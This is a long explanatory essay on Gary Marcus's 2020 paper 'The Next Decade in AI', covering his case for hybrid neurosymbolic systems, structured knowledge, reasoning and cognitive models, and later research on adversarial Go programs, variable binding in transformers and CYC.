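# Gary Marcus's "The Next Decade in AI" (2020) and its four steps toward robust AI

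## What the paper proposed and what it meant by robust AI

*The Next Decade in AI* (2020), by Gary Marcus, proposes how to build artificial intelligence that people can rely on. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has written about the limits of neural networks since the 1990s. By 2020 deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples, dominated AI research, and most of the effort went into bigger networks, more data and more computing power. Marcus argued that this would not be enough to make AI reliable. He wanted to combine neural networks with explicit knowledge, reasoning and internal models of the world, all concerns of an older tradition in AI.

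### The setting

The paper is partly a reflection on a public debate between Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, held in Montreal on 23 December 2019. Marcus agreed with Bengio, whom he quotes, that current methods seem weak when they have to generalise beyond the training distribution, meaning the range of cases that a system's training examples represent. They disagreed about how to fix this. Bengio wanted to extend deep learning, for instance with techniques for inferring causes from shifts in the data. Marcus liked the idea but doubted that it would be enough, writing that "stronger medicine may be needed."

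Marcus mainly had in mind GPT-2, a large language model (a neural network that learns to predict text) from 2019. Given the words "Two soldiers walked into a bar", GPT-2 added that the bar was in Mosul and that the soldiers spent all their money on drinks, although nobody had programmed any facts about soldiers, bars or money into it. On other prompts it failed to keep track of very simple situations, and those failures mattered more to Marcus than its fluency.

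Many researchers saw the absence of hand-written knowledge as a virtue. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), had made the case in a widely read essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He concluded from seventy years of AI that general methods which exploit computing power eventually win by a large margin, and that building in human knowledge tends to get in their way. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples all come from closed-ended domains (games, object classification and speech recognition), whereas common sense is open-ended. He contrasted them with Apollo 13, where people had to solve an air-filter problem on a damaged spacecraft while the astronauts were running out of air. Unlike a game of Go, which a program can practice millions of times, such an emergency happens once.

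When the paper came out, Marcus was chief executive and co-founder of a company called Robust.AI, as The Next Web's *Study* (2020) mentioned in its coverage.

### What "robust" means

Marcus defines robust AI as a system that uses its knowledge in a "systematic" and "reliable" manner across many different kinds of problem. It need not be superhuman or improve itself. He does not define the two quoted words separately, but his examples suggest that using knowledge systematically means applying it to every case of the same kind, so that a system that knows what a school bus is can recognise one in any position. Using it reliably seems to mean doing this every time, so that people can count on the system at home, on the road or in a hospital. He adds in a footnote that trust requires values and good engineering practice as well as reliability.

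The rest of the sentence is about handling new situations. A robust system combines knowledge from several sources so that it can reason "flexibly and dynamically" about the world, and it transfers what it learns in one context to another. For example, a program that has mastered a board game should cope with a board of a different size, and one that has mastered a video game should cope with another that has the same logic but different characters.

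Marcus's standard is that robust AI should do all this "in the way that we would expect of an ordinary adult." This standard is lower than it may sound, because he cares much more about how reliably a mind uses its knowledge than about how much it has. He considers even his own children, then five and seven, mostly robust. They could not follow Shakespeare, but they could handle all sorts of playgrounds and understand an enormous number of children's books.

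The standard is also vague. Ordinary adults make mistakes, and Marcus gives no error rate or set of tasks that would separate a robust system from one that is merely very good. Anyone judging whether AI has since become robust has to choose their own threshold.

Marcus contrasts robust AI with narrow and pointillistic intelligence. Narrow intelligence does one thing extremely well, such as playing chess or identifying dog breeds, but needs extensive retraining when the task changes even modestly. Pointillistic intelligence, a term Marcus introduces, works in many cases within a task but fails, somewhat unpredictably, in others that look much the same.

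He gives two examples of the pointillistic kind. One is a vision system that recognises school buses in general but misses a bus lying on its side on a snowy road. The other is a reading system. Researchers gave it a passage about American football's Super Bowl, which said that John Elway had led his team to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, the system correctly answered Elway. The researchers then added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean. The added sentence resembled the question, but it named a different game and gave a different number, which was not an age.

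Both examples come from researchers who were looking for ways to fool these systems. They show that such failures exist, but not how often an ordinary user would run into one. For Marcus, the problem is unpredictability, because a user who cannot tell in advance which cases the system will get wrong has to check them all.

Marcus calls robust AI a more modest goal than artificial general intelligence, which is AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, and a step towards it. He does not always keep the two goals separate. Later in the paper he describes the family of designs he favours as the right focus for research "towards general intelligence". He also repeats a recipe for ultimately achieving general intelligence from *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

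### The central claim and the four steps

Marcus's central claim, which he also calls his strongest, is that AI systems need to reason over detailed, structured internal models of the world, drawing on substantial knowledge. Many cognitive scientists think that people and animals work in a cycle: they perceive, use what they perceive to update an internal model of the world, and consult that model to make decisions. Video games work similarly. The program keeps a record of each character's location, health and possessions, updates it as the player acts, and uses it to determine what happens next. Marcus argues that AI systems without such models and knowledge "will forever resemble GPT-2". He expects them to get some things right but to be unreliable, especially when circumstances differ from the training data.

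The four steps are his route to such systems:

1. Build hybrid architectures, which combine neural-network learning with symbol-manipulation, the computing with variables and rules that underlies ordinary software.
2. Build large stores of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal, on a framework that is partly innate, meaning present before the system learns anything.
3. Develop tools for reasoning over that knowledge that remain workable at scale.
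4. Develop ways for a system to form cognitive models, which are records of particular people, things and events, from what it reads or sees, and to keep them up to date.

The order matters. Marcus conjectures that nobody can automate the fourth step adequately without the other three.

Marcus writes that hybrids are "necessary for robust intelligence, but not sufficient". He compares his proposal to the advice that a web browser should be written in a general-purpose programming language: "Great, and true, and ... now what?" Even the four steps together might fall short, though he believes they would bring the field much closer to AI that people can trust. He also asks for measures beyond the four steps, such as the redundancy and stated tolerances that other branches of engineering use.

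A claim of necessity is a bold one all the same. One dependable system that lacked the ingredients would be enough to sink it.

### Go as a test case

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. In 2020 it seemed to beat people robustly, although nobody could say what sort of reasoning it was doing. If its play was robust, then robustness does not require understanding.

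The objection confuses people's understanding of AlphaZero with AlphaZero's understanding of the board. Marcus's claim is about the latter, and people's inability to follow AlphaZero's reasoning does not settle it. He could also have answered that a program that plays only Go is narrow by definition, because Go is a single closed-ended game. The objection still has some force, because if self-play alone can make a program dependable at Go, it is fair to ask why more training of the same general sort should not make other programs dependable at other tasks.

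Later experiments undercut the premise. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public, which learns much as AlphaZero does. They trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see its weights. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to surpass the best humans.

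Amateurs beat the program, but it won against KataGo by luring its opponent into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a danger KataGo did not detect in time. Human experts learned the tactic and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues describe parallel work in which other researchers attacked a replica of AlphaZero and won 65% of games, at a setting where the replica played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

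The weakness has been hard to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences:

- The first was to train KataGo on positions taken from the attack. The defended program never lost to the original attacker, but once the researchers had trained that attacker further, it won up to 92% of games.
- The second was an arms race of nine rounds between attacker and defender. The last attacker still won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move.
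- The third was to swap KataGo's type of neural network for another type, a vision transformer. The resulting program fell to ring attacks as well.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that leading Go programs fail to represent a shape that amateurs learn easily, even after training on many examples of it. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since playing only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore.

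These failures are pointillistic in Marcus's sense, and they occur in the kind of domain he had conceded to Sutton, so he seems to have conceded too much. The results support his remedy less well. KataGo pairs its neural network with a search through a tree of possible moves, and Marcus counts the same pairing in AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as a hybrid of neural and symbolic methods. A hybrid design, his first step, therefore did not make KataGo robust. That fits his warning that hybrids are not sufficient, but nobody has shown that the remaining steps would make it robust.

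The test was also severe, because an attacker could practise against a frozen copy of the program, an advantage no opponent has had against a human player. Defence did help. One new attacker won 81% of games against the program trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, but only 4% when that program searched eight times as many positions.

### Reception in 2020 and 2021

Marcus had published a long critique of deep learning in 2018, and a common complaint was that he offered no alternative. The 2020 paper gave him an answer. The first press coverage was warm. The Next Web presented the paper as an expansion of his side of the debate with Bengio, and compared current AI to a chicken that plays tic-tac-toe without understanding what it is doing. TechTalks' *The case for hybrid artificial intelligence* praised his persistence, comparing it to that of the deep-learning pioneers during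 the decades when few people cared about neural networks. Both articles largely retold his argument in his own words.

The researchers who used the paper most already worked on combining logic with neural networks. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) quoted Marcus's proposal at length and valued his attempt to define hybrid systems, because they thought deep learning itself lacked a clear definition. They also reported that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had told a conference in early 2020 that deliberate thinking involves some manipulation of symbols, much as Marcus held. This support was not entirely independent, since Marcus thanks all three for comments on drafts and cites earlier work by d'Avila Garcez and Lamb as foundational.

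Marcus quotes several deep-learning researchers who had stated their objections before the paper came out. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, had called European investment in hybrids a "huge mistake". After the debate, Bengio bet that variants of deep learning could achieve the symbol-like computation that people perform, on a very different substrate from classical AI. Marcus also describes a chilling effect on younger researchers. One, from a prominent deep-learning lab, told him privately that they had wanted to publish something on symbolic AI for two years but held back each time for fear of harming their future career.

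Marcus did not change his mind after the release of GPT-3, the much-praised successor to GPT-2. In a 2021 Carnegie Council interview, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, he said that people should stop putting all their attention on such models. He returned to an example from the paper, in which someone who sees a car-like shape in the water dismisses it as noise because cars do not float, and said that the systems of the day "don't really have a sense of what makes sense."

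## Why Marcus wanted symbols and learning in one system

Marcus's case for a hybrid architecture, the first of the four steps, is based on an argument about generalisation that he had been making since 1998. He illustrates the argument with a small task that involves only simple arithmetic.

### The identity example

A neural network receives four binary digits and has to copy them. It trains on four numbers, 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, each paired with itself. People who see these pairs soon conclude that the output always equals the input. The network is a multilayer perceptron, a plain design in which each layer of units feeds the next. It has an input unit and an output unit for each digit, with a layer of hidden units in between. After training it typically does this:

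| Test input | Correct copy | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The number 0110 was new to the network, but the training numbers included 1s in the second and third places. None had a 1 in the last place, because all four were even, and even binary numbers end in 0.

The failure follows from how such networks learn. Every output unit has its own weights, which are the strengths of its connections from the hidden units. With a standard measure of error, each training example changes a weight by

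η × (t − o) × h

where h is the activity of the hidden unit, o is what the output unit produced, t is the target and η is a small constant. For the last output unit t is always 0, while o lies between 0 and 1. So long as hidden activities are never negative, training can only push that unit's weights down, and the unit learns to produce 0 whatever comes in. The other three output units do learn to copy, but nothing in the procedure applies their solution to the fourth. The input side has a matching problem. Weights leaving an input unit change in proportion to that unit's activity, and the last input unit was silent throughout training, so its weights keep their random starting values.

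Marcus reports that adding hidden layers, or more units within them, does not help. He also mentions a system that learned arithmetic from examples and could add ones up to a total of 6 but failed at 7 and above, whereas a programmer would expect a loop to handle larger counts too.

### The argument for a hybrid

Ordinary software avoids this problem by using what Marcus calls symbol-manipulation. It has four ingredients: variables, such as x; instances, such as the number 3; bindings, which temporarily tie a variable to an instance; and operations over variables, such as y = x + 2. The operation works for every number x can take, including numbers nobody has tried before. Likewise, a microprocessor's instruction for shifting a row of bits works the first time it runs, because its designers defined it for every bit.

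Marcus regards a symbol as just a way of encoding something, such as the pattern of bits that stands for a letter, and thinks that all current AI systems use symbols. But he thinks most neural networks lack operations over variables.

His argument then runs as follows:

1. Much useful knowledge is abstract and covers cases that nobody has met yet.
2. Networks like the multilayer perceptron do not reliably extend what they learn to such cases.
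3. Operations over variables do, and they are the only machinery known to do so.
4. That machinery does not explain learning, at which neural networks excel.
5. Robust AI therefore needs both, or something like both.

Marcus also argues that human minds contain such machinery. In a 1999 study, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants syllables in a simple pattern, such as ABB ("la ta ta"). The infants recognised the pattern in new strings whose syllables did not overlap in sound with the ones they had heard, so they could not have done this by remembering which syllables go together. Later work found signs of the same ability in newborns.

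### Objections to symbols and hybrids

Some researchers object that symbols are biologically implausible, since nobody has found them in the brain. Marcus replies that nobody has found out how a brain plays chess at Garry Kasparov's level either, and that the infants' behaviour is evidence that brains manipulate symbols somehow. He adds that AI could use symbols even if brains do not, since nobody thinks computers should do without floating-point chips just because brains lack them. This last reply is a good one for an engineer, but if AI need not work as the brain does, the infant study provides little evidence about what AI needs.

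Another complaint is that hybrids have not worked well in the past. Marcus calls this "bizarre" and lists recent successes, although he concedes that the early hybrids never got much traction and that their results were not compelling. He suspects that the neural networks of the time were too weak, and points out that many had written off deep learning itself in the early 2000s. One hybrid on his list uses a neural network to recognise objects in a picture and a symbolic program to answer questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Its lead developer, Jiayuan Mao, said in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) that a pure neural network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. She said the hybrid needs a tenth as many, and still reaches 92% with a hundredth.

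Marcus admits that symbolic systems have real problems with scaling, because they can face far too many possibilities to search in real time. He cites Google's Knowledge Graph, a huge database of facts, as at least a partial counterexample, and adds that nobody has proved adequate scaling impossible. The Knowledge Graph is weak evidence, though, since looking up a fact is much easier than chaining many facts together.

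None of this answers Sutton, who objects to people writing their own insights into machines. He still held that view in 2025, when he told Nature that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." But he conflates being symbolic with being manually crafted, and a network might acquire symbolic machinery that nobody crafted.

### Where the argument is open to attack

The identity example concerns one type of network and one way of encoding numbers, as Marcus acknowledges in a footnote. Suppose a single input unit held the whole number and a single output unit multiplied it by one weight. Training on even numbers would set the weight to 1, and the network would copy odd numbers perfectly. A network that used the same weights for every digit would also succeed, because what it learned about the first digit would apply to the last. Marcus could fairly answer that whoever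 chose these designs had built the rule in. The example would then support building in the right structure, which may be much less than a full system of variables and bindings.

The fourth premise is weaker than it seems, because some symbolic systems can learn. Marcus praises Flash Fill, a Microsoft Excel feature that works out a short program from a few examples the user types, and he calls it a symbolic system. He also mentions inductive logic programming, which learns rules from data without any neural network, but sets it aside as outside his scope. Marcus needs only the narrower claim that symbolic systems have not been able to learn from large, messy data such as images and ordinary prose.

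The argument depends mostly on the words "only known", which describe the state of knowledge in 2020 and could be made false by a new kind of network. Bengio was betting on such a network, one that would do symbol-like computation within deep learning. He expected these networks to have roughly human limits, such as coping with only a few levels of recursion, but also to handle learning and uncertainty and avoid the computation-heavy searches of classical AI.

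### Looking inside the network

Marcus accepts that Bengio might be right, but says that nobody can tell from a network's success alone, because its designer could have built something equivalent to a symbolic circuit without knowing it. He argues that the only way to settle the matter is to examine the network's components and see whether they map onto variables, instances, bindings and operations. If they do, that is a victory for both neural networks and symbol-manipulation. If a working network has no such components, "it would be a defeat for symbol-manipulation." His own "strong bet" is that any robust system will have some mechanism for binding variables and operating on them.

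In 2020 hardly anyone could carry out this test on a large network. Since then researchers have learned to copy internal activity from one run of a network into another and see how the answer changes. If changing one component affects the answer exactly as changing a variable would, that component probably functions as a variable.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, tested binding directly. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on 450,000 short programs. Each has sixteen assignments, such as "b = 8" or "q = b", and a last line that asks for the value of one variable. Finding that value can take up to four steps, and the program also contains assignments that lead nowhere. The network began at about 12% accuracy, having learned only that the answer is a digit. It then jumped to 56% by using a shortcut,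 giving the number from the first or second line. Finally it passed 99.9% on programs it had not seen. When the researchers swapped the number at the root of a chain and traced the effect, they found that the network had learned, without being built to do so, to pass the value along the chain from one position to the next, much as a computer reads and writes memory. However, it still used the shortcut for many programs whose answer was on the first line. The test programs also came from the same generator as the training programs, so the 99.9% is weak evidence of how the network would do on cases outside the training distribution.

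For a full-sized LLM, the best test uses the infants' own patterns. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made of arbitrary words and asked it to complete a third. It was right 95% of the time. They traced this to three groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text:

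- Early heads compare the words and mark each by its role, A or B.
- Middle heads predict which role comes next.
- Late heads fetch the word that currently fills that role.

To test the first two groups of heads, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which the same word played the role of A in one and B in the other. Copying the heads' activity from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer that the other rule required. Disabling the most important heads in any of the groups quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas nearly all the other heads in the same layers had to be disabled before that happened.

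These parts look very much like variables, bindings and a retrieval operation, but the supposed variables still carried traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why an LLM's reasoning sometimes depends on what it is reasoning about.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for structure of a more general kind. If a network simply added up a vector (a list of numbers) for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out identical. A tensor product representation avoids this by tying each word, or filler, to a role such as subject or object. The code for the whole sentence is

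W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for a filler and its role, ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and W and b stretch and shift the result. In his 2020 paper Marcus describes tensor products as a formal system for representing symbolic variables and their bindings, so finding them inside a network should count by his own lights.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal vectors of seven LLMs. When they replaced one model's own vectors for the input with the formula's output, the model, GPT-OSS, behaved largely the same on arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar tasks. They could also edit the encoding of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that a network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. Some choices of role fitted much worse than others, including one with 301 roles that fitted worse than one with 12, which suggests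 that the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit anything.

McCoy and colleagues also trained separate networks to reconstruct a sentence from an LLM's vector for the full stop at its end. For complicated sentences, these networks often did better with the formula's clean version of the vector than with the LLM's own. They infer that the LLM has the symbolic structure but implements it noisily. If so, an LLM can have bindings and still mix up who did what, the sort of failure that made Marcus want symbols.

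### Built in or learned

These findings support Marcus's view that capable systems bind variables, and also Bengio's view that deep learning can produce such systems without a separate symbolic component. The two views were never quite opposites, since Marcus allowed for neural networks that implement symbol-manipulation. But his practical advice was to build hybrids, which is less urgent if networks develop the necessary mechanisms on their own.

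In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They then altered the internal activity that seemed to encode the role and measured how often the answer changed to the one the other rule would give. In a transformer, this rate was near 0% after training on 200 different examples and 100% after 100,000. With two rules, it was 5% with a vocabulary of 100 words and close to 100% with 500 or more. The type of network made little difference, and even a multilayer perceptron, the type that fails Marcus's identity task, reached 100% in all five runs.

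They also ran a test that resembles the identity example. During training, half the words appeared only in role A and half only in role B. The researchers then swapped the roles. With a vocabulary of 100 words, both the transformer and the perceptron did badly, much as Marcus would predict for a network trained only on numbers whose last digit was 0. With 10,000 words, both succeeded.

So the second premise is too strong if it means that such networks can never generalise in this way, but it still holds as a claim about narrow training data. The perceptron that succeeded was trained on five million prompts, while the network in Marcus's example was trained on four, and infants need far fewer than five million. The swapped words had also appeared in the perceptron's training data, whereas the last input unit in the identity example had never been active during training.

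In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed that language networks of the day failed to apply abstract patterns to new words, a result Marcus cites to support his argument. Varied practice may be part of the remedy. In 2023 the same two researchers reported that a network could combine familiar words in new ways, much as people do, after meta-learning, in which it practised on many small tasks to learn how to learn new ones. Lake and four co-authors note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths et al., 2025) that the network matched people's varied answers, mistakes included, better than purely symbolic models did.

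Griffiths and colleagues conclude, contrary to the infant study, that if networks without built-in symbols can combine ideas and pick up rules quickly, the same behaviour in people no longer shows that human minds run on symbols. They still see a gap between these networks and a system that applies its rules systematically, because a misspelling or a change in capitalisation can lead an LLM to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. The networks also learned from text and code produced by symbol-using people, so symbols helped to shape them.

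It is hard to say what would now count as the defeat Marcus described, because his test can confirm his view much more easily than it can refute it. Researchers have mostly looked for variables in tasks that call for them, and showing that no part of a large network maps onto symbol-manipulation would require ruling out every possible mapping.

### What counts as a hybrid

Marcus has relied more on commercial products than on this research. In 2020 he counted Google Search and OpenAI's robot hand for solving Rubik's cube as hybrids, along with AlphaGo. Google Search combined neural networks with the Knowledge Graph. The robot hand learned to turn the cube, but a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out which turns to make. OpenAI's paper on the hand used the word "neural" thirteen times and never used "symbolic" or "hybrid".

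In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) added two LLM-based systems, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. Both can write and run Python programs and use the results. He quoted the machine-learning researcher François Chollet, who says that an LLM with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic. His main evidence was a graph from the launch of Grok 4, which showed the model doing much better on a hard exam with tools than without.

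In April 2026 Marcus went further in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, giving that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code's source code had leaked, and he pointed to a 3,167-line piece of its harness that consists largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. A harness is the ordinary program around an LLM that calls it in a loop, gives it tools and handles its output. He referred readers to the 2020 paper for what should come next, writing that "The first part has already come to pass."

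Critics say Marcus claims vindication too easily. In a Hacker News discussion of the 2025 essay *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter wrote that if a Python interpreter is a win for Marcus, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022, and added, "Looks like a surrender to me."

The 2020 text shows that Marcus did not change his definition of a hybrid. He had already applied the term to a program that calls Kociemba's algorithm before anyone had built one that calls Python, and the two are hybrids in the same sense. He never proposed abandoning neural networks. He has also acknowledged that "neurosymbolic AI" is a loose term, telling Scientific American that it is "a very large universe". *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, calls it a "broad church".

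The same text makes it hard to see the first step as new, because if Google Search was a hybrid in 2020, hybrids existed before Marcus recommended them. But the leading general-purpose systems now use symbolic tools too, and he deserves credit for urging that when much of the field was scornful. The definition of a hybrid still needs a limit. Marcus remarked in 2020 that conventional code specifies and runs virtually every neural network, so if any surrounding code were enough, GPT-2 would also be a hybrid. A sensible limit is that the symbolic part must help solve the problem, as Kociemba's algorithm does, and as Python does when it carries out a calculation.

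Claude Code meets this requirement whenever it runs the programs it writes. The leaked if-then rules are a weaker case, because Marcus infers their importance from their size and place in the program. He writes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, but he cites no comparison of the same LLM with and without those rules. Shortly afterwards, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus singled out "version 4.6" as impressive. That is the version number of the LLM inside Claude Code, which suggests that the neural half contributed a good deal to the improvement.

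That second essay does describe a proper comparison, in which researchers at Tufts University set robots the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack piece by piece. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural system. On a four-block version that none of the systems had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural systems never did. This is the advantage the identity example would lead us to expect. But Marcus notes that the hybrid was purpose-built, and that he wants a general system that works out for itself what each situation requires.

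The hybrids of 2025 and 2026 fall short of that standard, and Marcus has said so. In the essay on o3 and Grok 4, he called for much closer integration than adding a code interpreter to an LLM, and warned that leaving LLMs at the core "may be a mistake." An interpreter runs a program exactly as written, but the LLM still has to write the right program, and he expects it to do that worse the further a problem is from its training examples.

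## Abstract knowledge and reasoning over it

A hybrid system can apply a rule to new cases, but it first needs useful rules. Marcus's second step is to give machines a large store of such knowledge, and his third is to give them the means to reason over it. The two steps belong together because the fact that broken bottles leak is useful only to a machine that can infer that the broken bottle in front of it is about to leak.

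### What GPT-2 knew about bottles

Marcus prompted GPT-2 with "If you break a glass bottle of water, the water will probably". One completion had the water flow out with a splashing noise, which is reasonable, but another had it roll, and a third had it "break some more". When the bottle held toy soldiers, GPT-2 predicted that they "will probably follow you in there." Its completions about fire were just as inconsistent. They included suggestions to use lighters and matches, but also to cover the fuse with a dry cotton ball.

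Marcus argues that GPT-2 had learned which words tend to occur together. Because people write about real bottles, these patterns carry some information about bottles, but they model how people use words, not the things the words stand for. He compares GPT-2 to Nigel Richards, who won a French Scrabble tournament without knowing French. He also tested GPT-2 on sentences modelled on the psychologist Frank Keil's experiments, which contrast what a thing looks like with what it is. GPT-2 wrote that a raccoon in a skunk costume "will be a skunk."

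These examples show that GPT-2's knowledge was unreliable, but not that predicting words must produce unreliable knowledge, because a network that predicts text well enough may have to represent the things the text is about.

### The knowledge Marcus wants

Marcus wants AI systems to have abstract knowledge, such as the fact that a bottle's contents can escape if the bottle breaks, other things being equal. Databases in 2020 had no good way to store and use this kind of knowledge, though they could easily store the fact that Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky. Marcus also wants much of the knowledge to be causal, so that a machine can reason about what would happen if things were different. For example, people know that Albany is the capital of New York State, and also that the state might choose another capital if Albany burned down.

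Abstract knowledge also has to allow for exceptions. Birds fly but penguins don't, and "mosquitoes carry malaria" is worth knowing even though only a small fraction do.

Marcus guesses that an average person knows millions of such facts, perhaps tens of millions. Machines would have to learn most of them, since the world keeps changing and nobody can write down in advance how next year's gadgets will work. But common sense is hard to collect from the web because, as CYC's founder Doug Lenat noted, writers leave out what their readers already know. Even with a complete collection, a machine would still have to find the right fact at the right moment. The plot of John Grisham's novel *The Firm* depends on how fast a photocopier works, and a reader has to connect that with how long the hero has before someone catches him. Marcus calls making such connections efficiently, at scale, "essentially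 an unsolved problem."

### The tea kettle

Marcus discusses in detail the everyday fact that water in a tea kettle with its lid on can only come out of the spout. In text generated by GPT-2, the water left through the top half of the kettle or leaked out underneath. Someone could add the fact to a database, but there are endless facts like it, so Marcus would rather have a machine derive them from more general knowledge.

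In 2017 he, Ernest Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue proposed a set of logical axioms about containers, none of which mentions kettles. Slightly simplified, they include these:

- The world consists of objects that move through space over time.
- Two distinct objects cannot overlap in space.
- A quantity of liquid has a fixed volume but can take any shape.
- A closed container completely surrounds an inner cavity.

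Marcus does not write out the derivation, but it would go roughly like this:

1. Water that leaves the kettle starts inside the cavity and ends up outside it.
2. Things move along continuous paths, so the water must cross the edge of the cavity somewhere.
3. It cannot cross where there is metal, because two objects cannot overlap.
4. With the lid on, there is metal everywhere except at the spout.
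5. The water therefore leaves by the spout. It can fit through a narrow one because liquids change shape, whereas a potato would be stuck.

Only the fourth line is about this particular kettle. A robot that could see where the metal was could therefore handle a strange design, such as the antique kettle Marcus shows, which has an almost hidden spout. He hopes an extended version would work for yarn feeders, which hold a ball of yarn in place while someone pulls out a single strand.

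The conclusion holds only in ordinary circumstances, since a kettle can crack and steam can escape around a loose lid. A bigger problem is that the robot would need other machinery to connect the axioms with what it sees, and Marcus knew of no system that could learn such axioms. His best example of the second step therefore depended on people writing the knowledge by hand, which he hoped machines could mostly avoid.

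### What to build in

Marcus suggests that some of these axioms could be innate and the rest learned. A learner that starts with more knowledge has fewer possibilities to consider. He favours built-in frameworks for time, space and causality, an idea he traces to Immanuel Kant and the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Spelke argues that children could hardly learn how objects behave if they could not first pick them out from their surroundings. Marcus asks why every AI system should have to learn for itself that hidden objects still exist.

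Marcus's best evidence is convolution, a design for image-recognition networks that applies the same feature detectors across the whole picture. In 1989 Yann LeCun showed that a convolutional network recognised digits more accurately than a simpler network without convolution. Researchers adopted the design enthusiastically, and Marcus thinks it is arbitrary to stop at convolution.

In the Montreal debate, Bengio accepted convolution because it takes only "three lines of code", but he worried about building in much more. In response, Marcus writes that more than 90% of the genome is active in the developing brain, and that many genes are active only in particular areas, where they produce detailed initial structure. A modest number of genes can specify a complicated structure because they work as compressed building instructions. Computers have gigabytes of memory, so there is even less need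 to limit how much is built into them. Marcus thinks designers should look for the priors that best help learning, however many there are.

The genome does show that a learner can start with a great deal built in. But finding the right priors is harder than storing them, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find them. Convolution may have worked so well because it assumes so little. It treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears, and the network learns which patterns matter. It isn't obvious that anyone could write a framework for causality that assumes as little.

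### CYC and Romeo and Juliet

A machine that can reason doesn't have to memorise everything. A system with the rule that all humans are mortal doesn't need separate entries for Plato, Aristotle and everyone else. Marcus's main example of reasoning over a large body of knowledge is CYC, the project Lenat began in 1984 to write common sense by hand in formal logic.

In 2019 Lenat described how CYC reasons about *Romeo and Juliet*. CYC's staff had translated the story into logic by hand, including what the characters do, know, intend and expect at particular moments. CYC combined the story with general knowledge, such as the fact that drinking a certain poison kills at once, to reach conclusions about the characters. Marcus suggests that CYC could derive some of this knowledge from broader rules. For example, it could infer from the rule that obligations apply only to the living that the dead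 don't have to marry anyone. This helps to explain why a young woman facing an unwanted wedding might want her family to think she had died.

Marcus calls CYC "an existence proof that subtle reasoning is possible" when a system combines abstract knowledge with formal logic. He acknowledges that the project took thousands of person-years, that its commercial uses seemed modest, and that most people who had heard of it considered it a failure. CYC could not read the play on its own, and very few problems come already translated into logic. He also suspects that CYC was brittle and does not know how well it handled uncertainty.

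CYC is a narrower existence proof than it sounds. Before it started, people had already decided which facts about the play mattered and how they related, which is much of the work of understanding a play.

### CYC and language models together

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) list sixteen abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, including explaining its answers and revising its beliefs when new information arrives. They argue that LLMs lack most of them. For example, ChatGPT told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

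CYC can work out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. It has rules that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant achievement, that people are happy when someone they love achieves something, and that happy people smile. CYC assumes that the person is not smiling and combines statements, two at a time, until it reaches a contradiction. It then concludes that the person is smiling, and the chain of steps also serves as an explanation.

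Each step is logically sound, but the rules are only usually true, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. The uncertainty grows with the length of the chain. If a hundred rules each held 99% of the time, independently of one another, all of them would hold only 37% of the time. CYC therefore collects arguments on both sides and generally gives priority to the more specific ones. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but if most people in Vitoria speak Basque, CYC would conclude that Fred, who lives there, speaks Basque.

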